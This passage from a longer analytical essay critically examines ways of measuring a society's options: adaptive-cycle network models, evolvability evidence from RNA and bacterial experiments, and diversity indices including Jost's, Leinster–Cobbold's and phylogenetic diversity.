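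T(J→I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ, jₙ) · log [p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ, jₙ) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ)]

If last year's fox numbers do nothing to improve a forecast of this year's rabbits, the two probabilities in the brackets are equal. The logarithm is then zero, and so is the transfer from foxes to rabbits. Repeating the calculation for every pair produces a network of arrows with different weights. Let T be the sum of all the weights, out(J) the sum leaving J, and in(I) the sum arriving at I. Then:

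Potential = −Σ T(J→I) · log [T(J→I) / T]

Connectedness = Σ T(J→I) · log [T(J→I) · T / (out(J) · in(I))]

Suppose that A and B each send one unit to both C and D. The four arrows have a total weight of 4, and with base-2 logarithms, potential is 8 and connectedness is 0. If A instead sends two units only to C, and B sends two only to D, the total is still 4, but potential falls to 4 and connectedness rises to 4. Potential is higher when information takes many routes, and connectedness is higher when each component has a fixed partner. Potential minus connectedness is one measure of slack in the network.

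Zu Castell and Schrenk measure resilience using the eigenvalues of matrices built from the network. An eigenvalue is a number that summarizes how a matrix behaves. The smallest nonzero one indicates how easily the loss of a few links could cut off part of the network.

Zu Castell and Schrenk tried the method on a computer simulation of evolving genotypes, on the economies of Germany, Greece and Italy from 2004 to 2015, and on a plot of prairie plants in Kansas. In the simulation, connectedness peaked when resilience dropped, and vice versa. Germany appeared to go through a complete cycle during the euro crisis. They concluded that they had detected the predicted cyclic behaviour in all the systems, although they could not confirm that the back loop is generally shorter than the front loop.

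Part of this agreement comes from the formulas. Doubling the weight of every arrow doubles both potential and connectedness but halves resilience, because in all three cases zu Castell and Schrenk divided by the largest weight in the network. So whenever the overall flow of information rises or falls without changing its pattern, resilience must move in the opposite direction from potential and connectedness. The pattern of arrows also changes in real data, so the formulas don't fully determine the result, but it is weaker confirmation than it appears.

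Because of the same feature, potential and connectedness tend to move together, whereas Holling expected potential to be high and connectedness low during reorganization. Greece came closest to that combination after 2012, when its potential kept rising and its connectedness fell. Zu Castell and Schrenk called this behaviour atypical and suggested that outside aid had triggered the growth.

The real data sets were also small. The economic series had 12 yearly values and the prairie series had 14. Each prairie network used six yearly surveys, which zu Castell and Schrenk interpolated to 18 points. With 39 species there are 1,482 possible arrows, and at their 5 percent significance level about 74 would pass the test by chance even if no species affected any other.

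Zu Castell and Schrenk also had freedom in interpreting their results. They compared the computed phases with interest rates on government bonds, which rise when investors lose trust. The rates matched the phases reasonably well for Germany and Italy. In Greece they rose steeply just as the calculation showed growth, and zu Castell and Schrenk attributed the mismatch to European assistance. On the prairie, a breakdown came a year before a planned burn, which they attributed to drought. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results, a habit the 2024 review criticized.

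*Plankton interaction networks under human pressure* (Balkoni, zu Castell and colleagues, 2026) later applied the method to better data, monthly counts of 74 kinds of North Sea plankton from 2000 to 2020. It separated connectedness from the total flow of information, which removes one source of the automatic pattern, and changed the resilience measure because the original was prone to estimation artifacts. Total flow, which stood in for potential, peaked in 2005 and 2014 and dropped in 2009–2010 and 2016. Two peaks in 21 years are too few to establish a cycle, and most abrupt changes in the network did not coincide with abrupt changes in the environment.

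Schweitzer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had not found adaptive cycles empirically. Zu Castell and Schrenk had already reported finding some, so the claim is a little too strong, but it is understandable given the problems with their evidence. Schweitzer and colleagues want to make the cycle testable by measuring a group's robustness and adaptivity from records of who works with whom, using teams of software developers as examples. Robustness is the group's ability to withstand a shock, and adaptivity should estimate how many options it has in a given situation. Their method comes closest to counting options, but they limit it to groups of about 100 people. They say it is not meant to describe very large social systems, such as political parties or the population of a city, which also excludes civilizations.

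### Theory, model or vocabulary

The adaptive cycle rules out very little, which is a weakness in a theory. A system can skip phases, reverse them or stay in one indefinitely, and an observer can choose the level at which to look for them. Researchers have applied the cycle to traffic jams and to centuries of archaeological history. According to Rocha and colleagues, Gunderson and Holling themselves presented panarchy as a metaphor for what might be rather than a theory of what is.

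Panarchy is therefore best described as a vocabulary. Zu Castell and Schrenk's calculations are a model, because they turn the vocabulary into numbers that could be wrong, but a failure of their formulas would not refute panarchy. A theory might develop from one of panarchy's narrower claims. For example, researchers could measure connectedness in many fisheries or firms and predict, before any shock, that the most connected will suffer the largest collapses. They could then compare those predictions with a simpler account in which collapses are due to chance alone.

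The adaptive cycle is still a useful vocabulary for thinking about optionality. It prompts planners to ask how much of a society's wealth people could redirect, what would remain to rebuild from after a collapse, and whether stability comes from suppressing alternatives. But planners cannot use it to identify which phase a civilization is in, so this research does not support advice that depends on knowing the phase, such as a warning that collapse is near.

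## Evolvability as the capacity to produce useful new variants

The adaptive cycle describes when a system reorganizes but gives little guidance on which new forms the system could take. Evolutionary biologists study that question as evolvability, the capacity of a population or lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can act on.

A genotype is the genetic information an organism carries. A phenotype is the set of traits that develop from that information and the organism's surroundings. A mutation is a change in the genotype, usually a copying error. Selection occurs when organisms with some phenotypes leave more offspring than others, so their genotypes become more common. Selection can act only on variants that exist. If no beetle in a population ever inherits a tolerance for heat, the population cannot evolve that tolerance, however many beetles die in hot summers.

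### Three meanings of the word

Biologists use "evolvability" in at least three senses. The first is standing variation, the heritable differences among living members of a population, such as differences in the thickness of beetles' waxy coats. The second is the capacity to vary, the range of new phenotypes that further mutations could produce, such as a coat thicker than any living beetle has. The third is the capacity to innovate, a lineage's ability to acquire, over long periods, properties it never had before. Wagner (2005) uses the third sense in *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*.

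A population can have almost no standing variation and still produce new mutations, as inbred laboratory mice do. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance after decades of relaxed selection* separates a present trait from the capacity to evolve it. The bacteria in that study had lived without antibiotics for 50,000 generations, and their resistance to four drugs had tended to decay. The researchers then exposed them to the drugs and measured how far resistance could rise again.

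Evolvability differs from resilience, because a resilient lineage can last for hundreds of millions of years with hardly any change of form. It also differs from the adjustments an individual makes in its lifetime. A climber who spends weeks at high altitude makes more red blood cells, but her children do not inherit the extra cells. The adaptive capacity of people and institutions resembles the climber's adjustment more than it resembles evolution, although people can teach their children what they have learned.

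### Measuring the variation that already exists

Standing variation is the easiest of the three to measure. Geneticists start from the additive genetic variance, V_A, which is the part of a trait's variance that comes from genes whose effects simply add up. This part makes offspring predictably resemble their parents. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, divide it by the square of the trait's mean:

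e = V_A / mean²

If a beetle population's average length is 100 units and V_A is 25, then e = 25 / 100² = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent. This is the expected proportional change in average length after one generation of selection of unit strength, under which a beetle 1 percent longer has about 1 percent more offspring. The average would rise from 100 to 100.25 units. If e stayed the same, it would double in about 278 generations.

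Many researchers instead measure evolutionary potential by heritability, which is V_A divided by the trait's total variance, V_P. That total includes differences due to food, weather and luck. The two measures can rank the same traits in opposite orders, as in this example with invented numbers.

| Trait | Mean | V_A | V_P | Heritability | Evolvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body length | 100 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 0.25% |
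| Eggs per brood | 10 | 4 | 40 | 10% | 4% |

Body length has a much higher heritability than brood size, but under equally strong selection, brood size would grow 16 times as fast in proportion to its mean. Food and weather make brood size vary widely, which lowers its heritability without reducing the genetic variation. Similarly, in natural populations, traits closely tied to survival and reproduction tend to have low heritabilities and high evolvabilities, while body measurements tend to have the reverse.

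Researchers still dispute the choice. Arnold argued for heritability in a 2023 book, saying that mean-scaled variances are correlated with trait means and heritabilities are not. Hansen, Holstad and colleagues replied in *On the importance of scale in evolutionary quantitative genetics* (2024) that his result came from ignoring the traits' units. They value mean scaling because it expresses every change as a proportion, which lets researchers compare traits with different units. Their reply is persuasive for lengths and egg counts but less so for traits without a true zero. The evolvability of body temperature, for example, would depend on whether someone recorded it in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

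A more basic limit for civilizational optionality is that the measure gives only the speed of change over a few generations, along a dimension somebody has already chosen to measure. A biologist could in principle have calculated e for the size of a lungfish's lungs, but the result would not have helped predict the swim bladder.

### How robustness can help innovation

Several experiments and simulations indicated that robust lineages can be more evolvable than less robust ones. This is puzzling because a robust organism keeps its phenotype when its genes mutate, so its mutations should produce fewer new variants.

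Most of the theory comes from work on RNA, a chain molecule built from four chemical letters. The sequence of letters is the genotype, and the shape the chain folds into is the phenotype. Many sequences fold into the same shape. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) used a computer to fold all 4¹² (about 17 million) possible sequences of 12 letters and found only 57 shapes.

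A single mutation often turns one sequence into another with the same structure, and sequences connected in this way form a neutral network. Selection does not remove a mutation that leaves the structure unchanged, so over generations a population can drift along the network while its phenotype stays the same. But as it drifts, single mutations can reach different sequences off the network. A mutation that would have wrecked the molecule in one sequence may give it a useful new shape in another. Mutations therefore produce new phenotypes as the population spreads through the network.

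Drift has limits because a structure's sequences do not always form one connected network. In the survey by Aguirre and colleagues, the sequences for the 57 structures formed 645 separate networks, an average of about 11 per structure. A population on one network cannot reach the others by neutral single mutations.

In *Robustness and evolvability*, Wagner (2008) addressed the puzzle by measuring robustness and evolvability for both individual sequences and whole structures. Each sequence had 30 letters and 90 neighbours that differed from it by one letter. A sequence's robustness is the share of its neighbours that keep its structure, and its evolvability depends on how many different new structures the rest produce. A structure's robustness is the average robustness of all the sequences that fold into it, and its evolvability is the number of different new structures among those sequences'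 neighbours. Robustness correlated negatively with evolvability across 75,000 sequences (−0.64) but positively across 25,000 structures (0.55).

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a population with a fragile structure survives on only 10 different sequences, each with 40 new structures nearby. A population with a robust structure loses fewer members to harmful mutations and spreads over 50 sequences, each with only 20 new structures nearby. If none of the new structures overlap, the fragile population can reach 400 and the robust one 1,000. In reality some overlap, but Wagner found that most of the structures near different sequences in a network were different.

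Part of the 0.55 correlation comes from his method. The networks are too large to survey, so he multiplied the number of new structures near 100 sampled sequences by how common the original structure was. Common structures are also more robust, so this step raises the correlation. His simulation of evolving populations is better evidence. He started 20 populations from a common structure and 20 from a rare one, each with 500 identical sequences. Every sequence mutated in every generation, and he replaced those that lost their structure. After ten generations, the populations with the common structure could reach an average of 2,118 new structures with one mutation, compared with 874 for the others. When he repeated the test on 4,000 structures, the tendency was weaker but still clear, with a correlation of 0.27 between how common a structure was and how many new ones its population could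 reach.

RNA may be unusual, so other models are a useful check. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2013), in *A tractable genotype-phenotype map for the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, simulated square tiles that stick together into larger shapes, as proteins do when they form complexes. The more robust shapes again had more new shapes within reach. Critics have objected that this relation depends on strict and somewhat unrealistic biological assumptions, and agreement between two simplified computer models does not resolve this objection.

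#### When robustness hinders

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, worked out when robustness helps adaptation more than it hinders it. In their model, a fraction q of mutations are neutral, so q measures robustness. Each genotype can reach K of the P possible phenotypes, and every non-neutral mutation produces one of those K. A neutral mutation gives the genotype a new random set of K phenotypes. The environment then changes so that one of the P phenotypes becomes the best, and the model gives the average time until that phenotype appears.

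If K equals P, every genotype can already reach the best phenotype in one step, so drifting along the network doesn't help. Robustness then always slows adaptation, because it makes useful mutations rarer.

If K is 5 and P is 100, only about one genotype in 20 has the best phenotype within reach. Robustness increases the supply of such genotypes in proportion to q, but each produces the phenotype at a rate proportional to 1 − q. The product q(1 − q), which roughly approximates the combined effect, is 0.09 when q is 0.1, rises to 0.25 when q is 0.5, and falls back to 0.09 when q is 0.9. The full model also gives the fastest adaptation at an intermediate level of robustness, and that level is higher when K is a smaller share of P. With a larger population or a higher mutation rate, the results move back toward the simple expectation that robustness slows adaptation.

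Real RNA appears to be well inside the range where some robustness helps. Draghi and colleagues estimated that a typical 40-letter sequence could reach about 19 of more than 60,000 structures. Their simulated RNA populations also adapted fastest at intermediate robustness.

Laboratory evidence is more limited. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) found that more robust viruses were better at evolving tolerance to heat. But as Draghi and colleagues point out, researchers who compare only high-robustness strains with low-robustness ones cannot detect whether evolvability rises and then falls as robustness increases.

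Human institutions may combine the two properties less well than RNA does. Whitacre (2009), in *Degeneracy*, notes that people often design bureaucracies and operating systems to perform one function reliably, and then find them hard to adapt. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and attributes the pattern to planners removing degeneracy, the partial overlap between the jobs of different components. The RNA results also don't show that every kind of robustness helps a system adapt. A ministry whose hundred offices all follow one manual may deliver the same service through many disruptions, but it has no hidden differences to draw on when the service has to change. The robust RNA populations had such differences because many sequences could do the same job and the populations had time to spread among them.

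### Two experiments with bacteria

In 1988, researchers founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. They have kept the populations evolving ever since and have frozen samples every 500 generations, so they can revive old bacteria and rerun their evolution.

Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived four genetically distinct clones from one of these populations. Two had beneficial mutations that eventually took over the population, and two had mutations that later went extinct. When the clones competed, the eventual winners were significantly less fit than the eventual losers. The researchers then replayed evolution many times from these clones and concluded that the winners had probably prevailed because they could improve further. Science News' *In evolution, last really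 can be first* reports that the replays started from generation 500 and that the winners usually overtook the losers.

The difference lay in how mutations combined. Winners and losers had different versions of a gene called topA. The losers' version gave them a large early advantage, but it worked poorly with later mutations in other genes, such as spoT. The New York Times (2011) reports that those later mutations helped the losers a little and the winners a lot. To use invented numbers, the losers might be 10 points ahead of their ancestor and the winners 5, and then the next mutation adds 2 points to the losers and 10 to the winners.

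Anyone who had ranked the four clones by fitness at generation 500 would have picked the wrong pair to win. But the winners' potential for improvement helped them only because they survived until the helpful mutations arrived. If the losers' early lead had been larger, they could have driven the winners extinct first.

The winners had acquired their better version of topA by chance. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, asked whether selection could build up the capacity to evolve over many steps. Their bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, can mutate between two forms. One makes cellulose and grows as a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other makes no cellulose. They required each lineage to switch back and forth by mutation, allowing six days in one direction and three in the other. A single cell of the new form founded the next round.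 If a lineage failed to produce the required form, they counted it as extinct and replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

A three-year experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group died out entirely at its 48th switch. Two groups evolved faults in DNA repair that raised the mutation rate across the whole genome, about 300-fold in one and about 350-fold in the other.

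Lineages in the fourth group came to rely on a single regulatory gene, which accounted for 306 of 520 switches. Of those 306, 186 involved gaining or losing copies of one seven-letter stretch of DNA. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so one extra copy changes how everything after it is read. That disabled the gene and turned cellulose production on. Losing the extra copy repaired the gene and turned production off again. Cells are also prone to adding or dropping copies when they replicate repeated stretches, so every added copy made further switches more likely. In cells with six copies, this kind of mutation was more than 10,000 times as frequent in that gene as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere did not rise. Extinctions fell from 26 percent of lineages per switch to 10 percent.

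Barnett and colleagues then founded 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, reduced the populations to a thirtieth of their size and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of those went extinct at the next switch. Lineages that gained copies survived, and after ten switches they had eight extra copies on average.

The switch also had a benefit nobody had selected for. In the original experiment, 21 percent of the switches from mat to non-mat through the repeated stretch came with mutations elsewhere, compared with 6 percent of those by other routes. Some of these mutations proved beneficial in tests. Barnett and colleagues think cells that switch early have more time to adapt to other features of their surroundings.

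Barnett and colleagues traced the mechanism mutation by mutation, so their experiment is strong evidence that selection can produce evolvability. It's weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the local switch arose in one of four groups and the researchers themselves call the conditions contrived. The lineage also became very good at returning to two forms its ancestors had already had. The researchers suggest that several such switches could combine to help a lineage in situations it has never met. Ten independent switches would give 1,024 combinations, but the experiment produced only one.

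### Selected, or a by-product

Biologists disagree about whether evolvability evolves because it is useful or merely accompanies other traits. Sniegowski and Murphy, writing in 2006, were among those who questioned whether selection can favour a trait for a benefit that lies in the future. Draghi and Wagner (2009) report their further claim that selection among individuals can favour evolvability only where recombination, the mixing of genes between parents, is rare or absent. They also report that Lynch, in 2007, held that only selection between groups could increase it. (This is Günter Wagner, not the Andreas Wagner of the RNA studies.)

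Recombination matters because a gene that makes useful mutations more common benefits from them only if it is inherited with them. In bacteria that reproduce by copying themselves, the gene and the mutations are inherited together. In a sexual species, two unlinked genes have a 50% chance of being separated in each generation, so the chance that they stay together for ten generations is about one in a thousand.

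Draghi and Wagner (2008) answered two of the objections. The first was that selection for evolvability would require foresight. They replied that selection accumulates information about past environments, so it needs no foresight if future environments resemble them. They regard how close the resemblance is as an empirical question and see no logical paradox. The second objection was that only groups can be selected for evolvability. They cite a 1981 model against it that followed the fate of genes within a population.

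The bacterial experiments settle less than they might seem to. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the *Pseudomonas* result as proof that evolvability is more than a by-product. The result shows that it can be, but the sceptics had allowed for that. The *E. coli* populations are strictly asexual, as *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* notes, so they fall within Sniegowski and Murphy's exception. Barnett and colleagues imposed selection between lineages, which is close to what Lynch thought necessary. Their experiment does undermine the common assumption that mutations which increase evolvability bring no immediate benefit. Each mutation that led to the switch spread because it helped the cell at the time.

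Evolvability can arise without selection for it. In the RNA simulations, common structures gave access to more new ones because so many sequences fold into them. Wagner (2022) reviewed the question before the *Pseudomonas* experiment and thought that selection might have favoured evolvability itself, but found little experimental evidence for this.

Either answer is a problem for the argument from ecology that the structure of surviving lineages is a guide to coping with the unforeseen. If evolvability is mostly a by-product, a lineage's survival is weak evidence that its structure promotes evolvability. If selection did favour evolvability, the clearest mechanism depends on recurring challenges, which the lineage has already met, rather than unforeseen ones.

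### How close evolvability comes to optionality

Evolvability is closer to optionality than resilience is, because it concerns what a system could become. The hypothetical society with five good regimes ranked low on resilience, but it would score well on something like K, the number of different phenotypes one step away. For short RNA sequences, a computer can find K by folding every neighbour. Nobody has a comparable procedure for a constitution or an economy, and P, the total number of possible forms, cannot be counted.

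Having many variants within reach is also different from being able to reach a particular one. Wagner tested this by picking a target structure at random and letting a sequence mutate blindly until it produced that structure. The robustness of the starting sequence had almost no effect on how long this took. A typical search passed through 63 structures, so the properties of the starting point soon stopped mattering. Rare targets took longer to find, though the effect was fairly weak. If worthwhile futures are rare among possible futures, a society could have many options one step away and still be unlikely to find a good one without aiming for it.

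Evolvability also doesn't measure whether new variants are worth having. In biology, a useful variant is one that leaves more descendants, but people would judge their own future by a different standard. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, cite drug-resistant microbes and new pathogens as examples of how well life exploits new opportunities. Tumours are evolvable too. Their cells mutate and compete, and a drug that kills most of them can leave resistant ones to grow back.

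Producing variants faster can destroy options. Six of the 12 long-running *E. coli* populations evolved mutation rates about 100 times the original, and most of those later evolved lower rates. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* cites earlier work showing that lineages with high mutation rates tend to lose the ability to digest unused foods faster than other lineages do. They produce more variants in their present environment but become less able to live in a different one. The same study found no significant sign that they had lost more antibiotic resistance than the others, so the damage does not extend to every unused trait.

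Evolution also discards most of what it produces. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, 26 percent of lineages, or about two of the eight, went extinct at each switch, and even the improved lineages failed a tenth of the time. Barnett and colleagues replaced each extinct lineage with a copy of a surviving one. Without those replacements, all four groups would have died out early. Unlike towns and firms, which can sometimes copy a successful neighbour, a planet-wide civilization has no neighbour to copy.

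## Diversity as a measure of options

A civilization with no neighbour to copy has to find replacements among what it already has. If a staple crop fails or a way of running hospitals stops working, its people can switch to an alternative only if somebody has kept one going. Diversity is therefore an obvious proxy for how many options a civilization has, and an attractive one because people can count it, although it is difficult to decide what to count.

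### Variety, balance and disparity

Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, divides diversity into three properties. Variety is the number of types in a system, balance is how evenly the system is spread across them, and disparity is how much the types differ. Twenty kinds of beetle have plenty of variety, but Stirling considers them less diverse than a smaller set of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90 percent of its power from one of three very different sources could reasonably count as less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

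Variety and balance fit into a single number. Suppose a hospital buys a drug from four suppliers, and let *p* be each supplier's share. Shannon entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about which supplier a randomly chosen packet came from:

H = −Σ p ln p

The effective number of suppliers is e^H, the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same uncertainty. If the four suppliers have equal shares, H is 1.39 and the effective number is 4. If one has 85 percent and the others have 5 percent each, H falls to 0.59 and the effective number to about 1.8, even though the hospital still has contracts with four companies.

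Many ecologists report the entropy itself, or a similar raw index, and call it diversity. In *Entropy and diversity*, Lou Jost shows that this can be badly misleading. He imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none in common. A popular index, the chance that two randomly chosen birds belong to different species, is 0.98 for either community and 0.99 for both together. If every Indonesian bird were lost, the effective number of species would fall from 100 to 50, but a planner relying on the index would see a drop of only about 1 percent.

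Jost also gives a general formula, with a parameter *q* that sets how much rare types count:

D = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

| Value of *q* | Treatment of rare types | Four equal suppliers | Shares of 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Count as much as common ones | 4 | 4 |
| 1 (as a limit) | Count in proportion to their share | 4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | Count for less than their share | 4 | 1.4 |

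Jost prefers *q* = 1 because it favours neither rare nor common types. For measuring options, the best value depends on how fast a rare type can grow. If the hospital's main supplier closes tomorrow, three small firms cannot fill the gap, so 1.8 or 1.4 describes its position better than 4. Over 20 years, any of the three might become the main supplier. Solar panels produced a negligible share of the world's electricity for decades before they spread, and an index weighted by share would have barely counted them. A measure of long-run options should therefore give rare types more weight than a measure of present security does.

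Variety and balance both depend on what the analyst counts as a separate type. An electricity system with equal shares of coal, nuclear and renewable power has an effective number of 3. If the analyst splits the renewable third equally into wind, solar, hydro, tidal, biomass and landfill gas, the effective number rises to about 5.5, even though the power stations are the same.

Including disparity reduces this problem. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, give every pair of types a similarity Z between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). When *q* = 2, their effective number is

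D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The sum is the average similarity between two individuals picked at random. Suppose the hospital's four suppliers have equal shares, but three of them buy their active ingredient from one factory. If any two of those three have a similarity of 0.9, and the fourth has nothing in common with them, the average similarity is 9.4/16, or 0.59, so the four suppliers count as 1.7. Sharing a factory reduces the hospital's diversity about as much as the lopsided contracts did.

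Somebody still has to choose which similarities count. The same four suppliers would look quite different to an analyst who compared their home currencies. Stirling thinks no single index could combine the three properties in a way that everyone should accept, and he offers his own formula as a way to see how conclusions change with people's assumptions. That is sensible for a public debate about energy, but it means two honest analysts could disagree about whether a civilization has become more diverse over a century.

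Diversity also has a price. Standardization and economies of scale suffer, and deliberate diversification means using options that people would otherwise rank lower. Stirling adds the value of diversity to the performance of the individual options, with a weight δ for how much diversity matters. In the simplest case, technology A scores 10, technology B scores 8, they are entirely dissimilar, and A's share is *p*:

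Value = 10p + 8(1 − p) + δp(1 − p)

If δ is 2 or less, the best choice is to use only A. If δ is 4, the best mix is 75 percent A and 25 percent B, and average performance drops from 10 to 9.5. If δ is 10, A's share falls to 60 percent and performance to 9.2. Stirling suggests that a low δ may reflect confidence in the scores, and a high δ may reflect a wish to hedge against ignorance or avoid dependence on one technology. The formula shows how much performance is given up for diversity but doesn't determine the right δ. It also counts any type that differs from the rest as a gain, so an analyst has to exclude unwanted types, such as a new kind of terrorist group.

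### Response diversity and the insurance effect

Suppose ten species of bee pollinate an orchard. If all ten stay in their nests during cold rain, a cold, wet spring ruins the crop just as it would with one species. If even two or three of them fly in such weather, the farmer still gets some fruit. In 2003, Elmqvist and colleagues defined response diversity as the range of reactions to environmental change among species that contribute to the same ecosystem function.

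Slides by the ecologist Samuel Ross (2023) connect it to the insurance effect, which Yachi and Loreau modelled in 1999. In a diverse community, when some species decline, others are more likely to hold steady or increase, so total production varies less. The size of the effect depends on how closely the species' fortunes are linked. Suppose a system has *n* equal parts, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is ρ. A correlation of 1 means that they rise and fall together, and 0 means that neither helps to predict the other. The variance of their average is

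σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

The first term comes from the parts' separate fluctuations, which tend to cancel as more parts join, unlike the shared fluctuations that produce the second.

| Number of parts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50σ² | 0.60σ² | 0.75σ² |
| 10 | 0.10σ² | 0.28σ² | 0.55σ² |
| 100 | 0.01σ² | 0.21σ² | 0.505σ² |

Counting types is not enough, because the variance also depends on how correlated the parts are. With ten uncorrelated parts, the variance is a tenth of what it would be with one. With a correlation of 0.5, it is still more than half. Going from 10 parts to 100 at that correlation barely reduces the variance, whereas lowering the correlation among the ten from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts it by about half. Two uncorrelated parts together vary less than any number of parts with a correlation of 0.5.

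If the similarity Z between equally variable parts is their correlation, the effective number from Leinster and Cobbold's formula is exactly σ², the variance of each part, divided by the variance of their average. Ten equal parts with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair count as 1/0.55, or about 1.8 parts. Correlation is therefore a defensible choice of similarity for such parts, at least when the aim is to keep a total steady.

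But correlations come from records of past disturbances. Two varieties of wheat might react in opposite ways to drought and both die of the same new fungus. A farmer who had measured their response diversity over 50 years of weather would not have learned this. Correlations can also rise sharply in a crisis when several components fail for one shared reason, which is called common-cause failure. For disturbances nobody has seen, people have to rely on general disparity and hope that things that differ in many visible ways will also respond differently to the next shock.

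Walker, Crépin and Nyström argue in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy* (2023) that planners often ignore response diversity in cities, public health, transport and food production, and that societies can no longer take it for granted but must design and manage it. The formula supports part of their case, because it shows how little a planner achieves by adding more of the same. Designing for response diversity is harder when nobody knows what the parts will have to respond to.

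### Stability in random communities and in grasslands

Many ecologists in the 1950s thought that diverse communities were more stable than simple ones. In 1972, Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, published a mathematical result that pointed the other way. He considered a community of S species in which each would return to equilibrium by itself at a rate of 1. He then linked the species at random. C is the fraction of possible links that exist, and *s* is the typical strength of a link. For large communities, he found that the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

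s √(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is greater than 1. With *s* = 0.3 and C = 0.2, a community of 50 species gives 0.95 and is stable. A community of 100 species gives 1.34, so a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. Adding species destabilizes the community unless the links become weaker or fewer.

Real food webs are not random, and May took his result as a reason to look for the structures that let large communities persist. His result still shows that adding species does not necessarily make a system more stable.

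Experiments with grassland plants suggest that diversity has a benefit. In *Biodiversity Increases the Resistance of Ecosystem Productivity to Climate Extremes* (2015), Isbell, Craven and colleagues pooled 46 experiments that varied the number of plant species. During unusually wet or dry periods, productivity changed by about 50 percent in plots with one or two species and by about 25 percent in plots with 16 to 32. Diversity had no detectable effect on recovery. According to Mongabay's *Greater biodiversity makes ecosystems more resistant to climate change* (2015), both kinds of plot recovered within a year, which surprised the researchers.

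These results are compatible with May's. He asked whether every species in a community returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance, whereas Isbell and colleagues measured the total growth of all the plants during and after a large one. Total growth can stay steady while the growth of each species varies. If one grass produces 30 units in dry years and 70 in wet years, and another does the reverse, together they produce 100 units every year. The insurance effect depends on this kind of compensation.

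The grassland evidence supports its claim more strongly, because the experimenters controlled diversity directly and the result held across many sites, but the claim is narrow. Isbell and colleagues used "resilience" to mean the plots' return to normal, which Holling would call engineering resilience. They did not measure how severe a drought would have to be to turn the grassland into something else, such as the shrubland that spread over the Australian sheep farms. They showed that diversity halves the disruption to one total that people value, which is little evidence of how many different grasslands could have grown there afterwards.

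An economy can show the same pattern. National income may stay steady because growing industries offset declining ones, while each worker's job becomes less secure. A government that measured only national income would call the economy stable, though it may not be stable for a laid-off worker with one specialized skill.

### Phylogenetic diversity and the "maintenance of options"

Conservation biologists explicitly connect phylogenetic diversity, a measure the Australian biologist Daniel Faith proposed in 1992, to keeping options open. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature for governments, includes "maintenance of options" among nature's contributions to people. It uses phylogenetic diversity as one indicator of that contribution.

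The idea underlying Faith's measure is option value, which *Conserving avian evolutionary history can effectively safeguard future benefits for people* describes as the value of keeping the option to use benefits that are currently unknown or unexploited. Since nobody can list those benefits, the measure uses ancestry in their place. Species inherit most of their features from their ancestors, so two species that separated long ago have had more time to become different. Saving distantly related species should therefore preserve more features, including those nobody has studied.

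As *The EDGE2 protocol* explains, biologists compute the measure by adding up the lengths of the branches that connect a set of species on an evolutionary tree, usually in years. Take four invented species. A and B separated 2 million years ago, their common ancestor separated from C's line 10 million years ago, and D's line separated from all the others 50 million years ago. In millions of years, the branches are:

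- 2 for A alone and 2 for B alone
- 8 for the ancestor that A and B share after splitting from C
- 10 for C alone
- 40 for the ancestor that A, B and C share after splitting from D
- 50 for D alone

The total is 112. If a conservation agency can save only two species, saving A and B preserves 2 + 2 + 8 + 40 = 52, counting each branch back to the common ancestor of all four. Saving A and D preserves 2 + 8 + 40 + 50 = 100, or 89 percent of the total, with half the species. The two choices would look equal if the agency only counted species. Losing B alone would remove only 2 units, because A shares the rest of B's history.

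#### Whether ancestry predicts traits

In *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018) tested this reasoning, which they call the "phylogenetic gambit", on 4,616 mammal species, 9,993 bird species and 1,536 tropical fish species. For each family or region, they chose sets of species with the greatest phylogenetic diversity and measured the range of ecological traits, such as body mass and diet, that each set covered. They compared this with the range covered by random sets and by the best possible set.

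Sets chosen by ancestry scored 18 percent on average, where 0 means no better than random and 100 means as good as the best possible set. For example, if random sets covered 50 units of trait range and the best set covered 100, a score of 18 percent would mean covering 59 units. The average was positive in 88 percent of the families and regions. But in 36 percent of trials, the set chosen by ancestry covered a narrower range than a random one.

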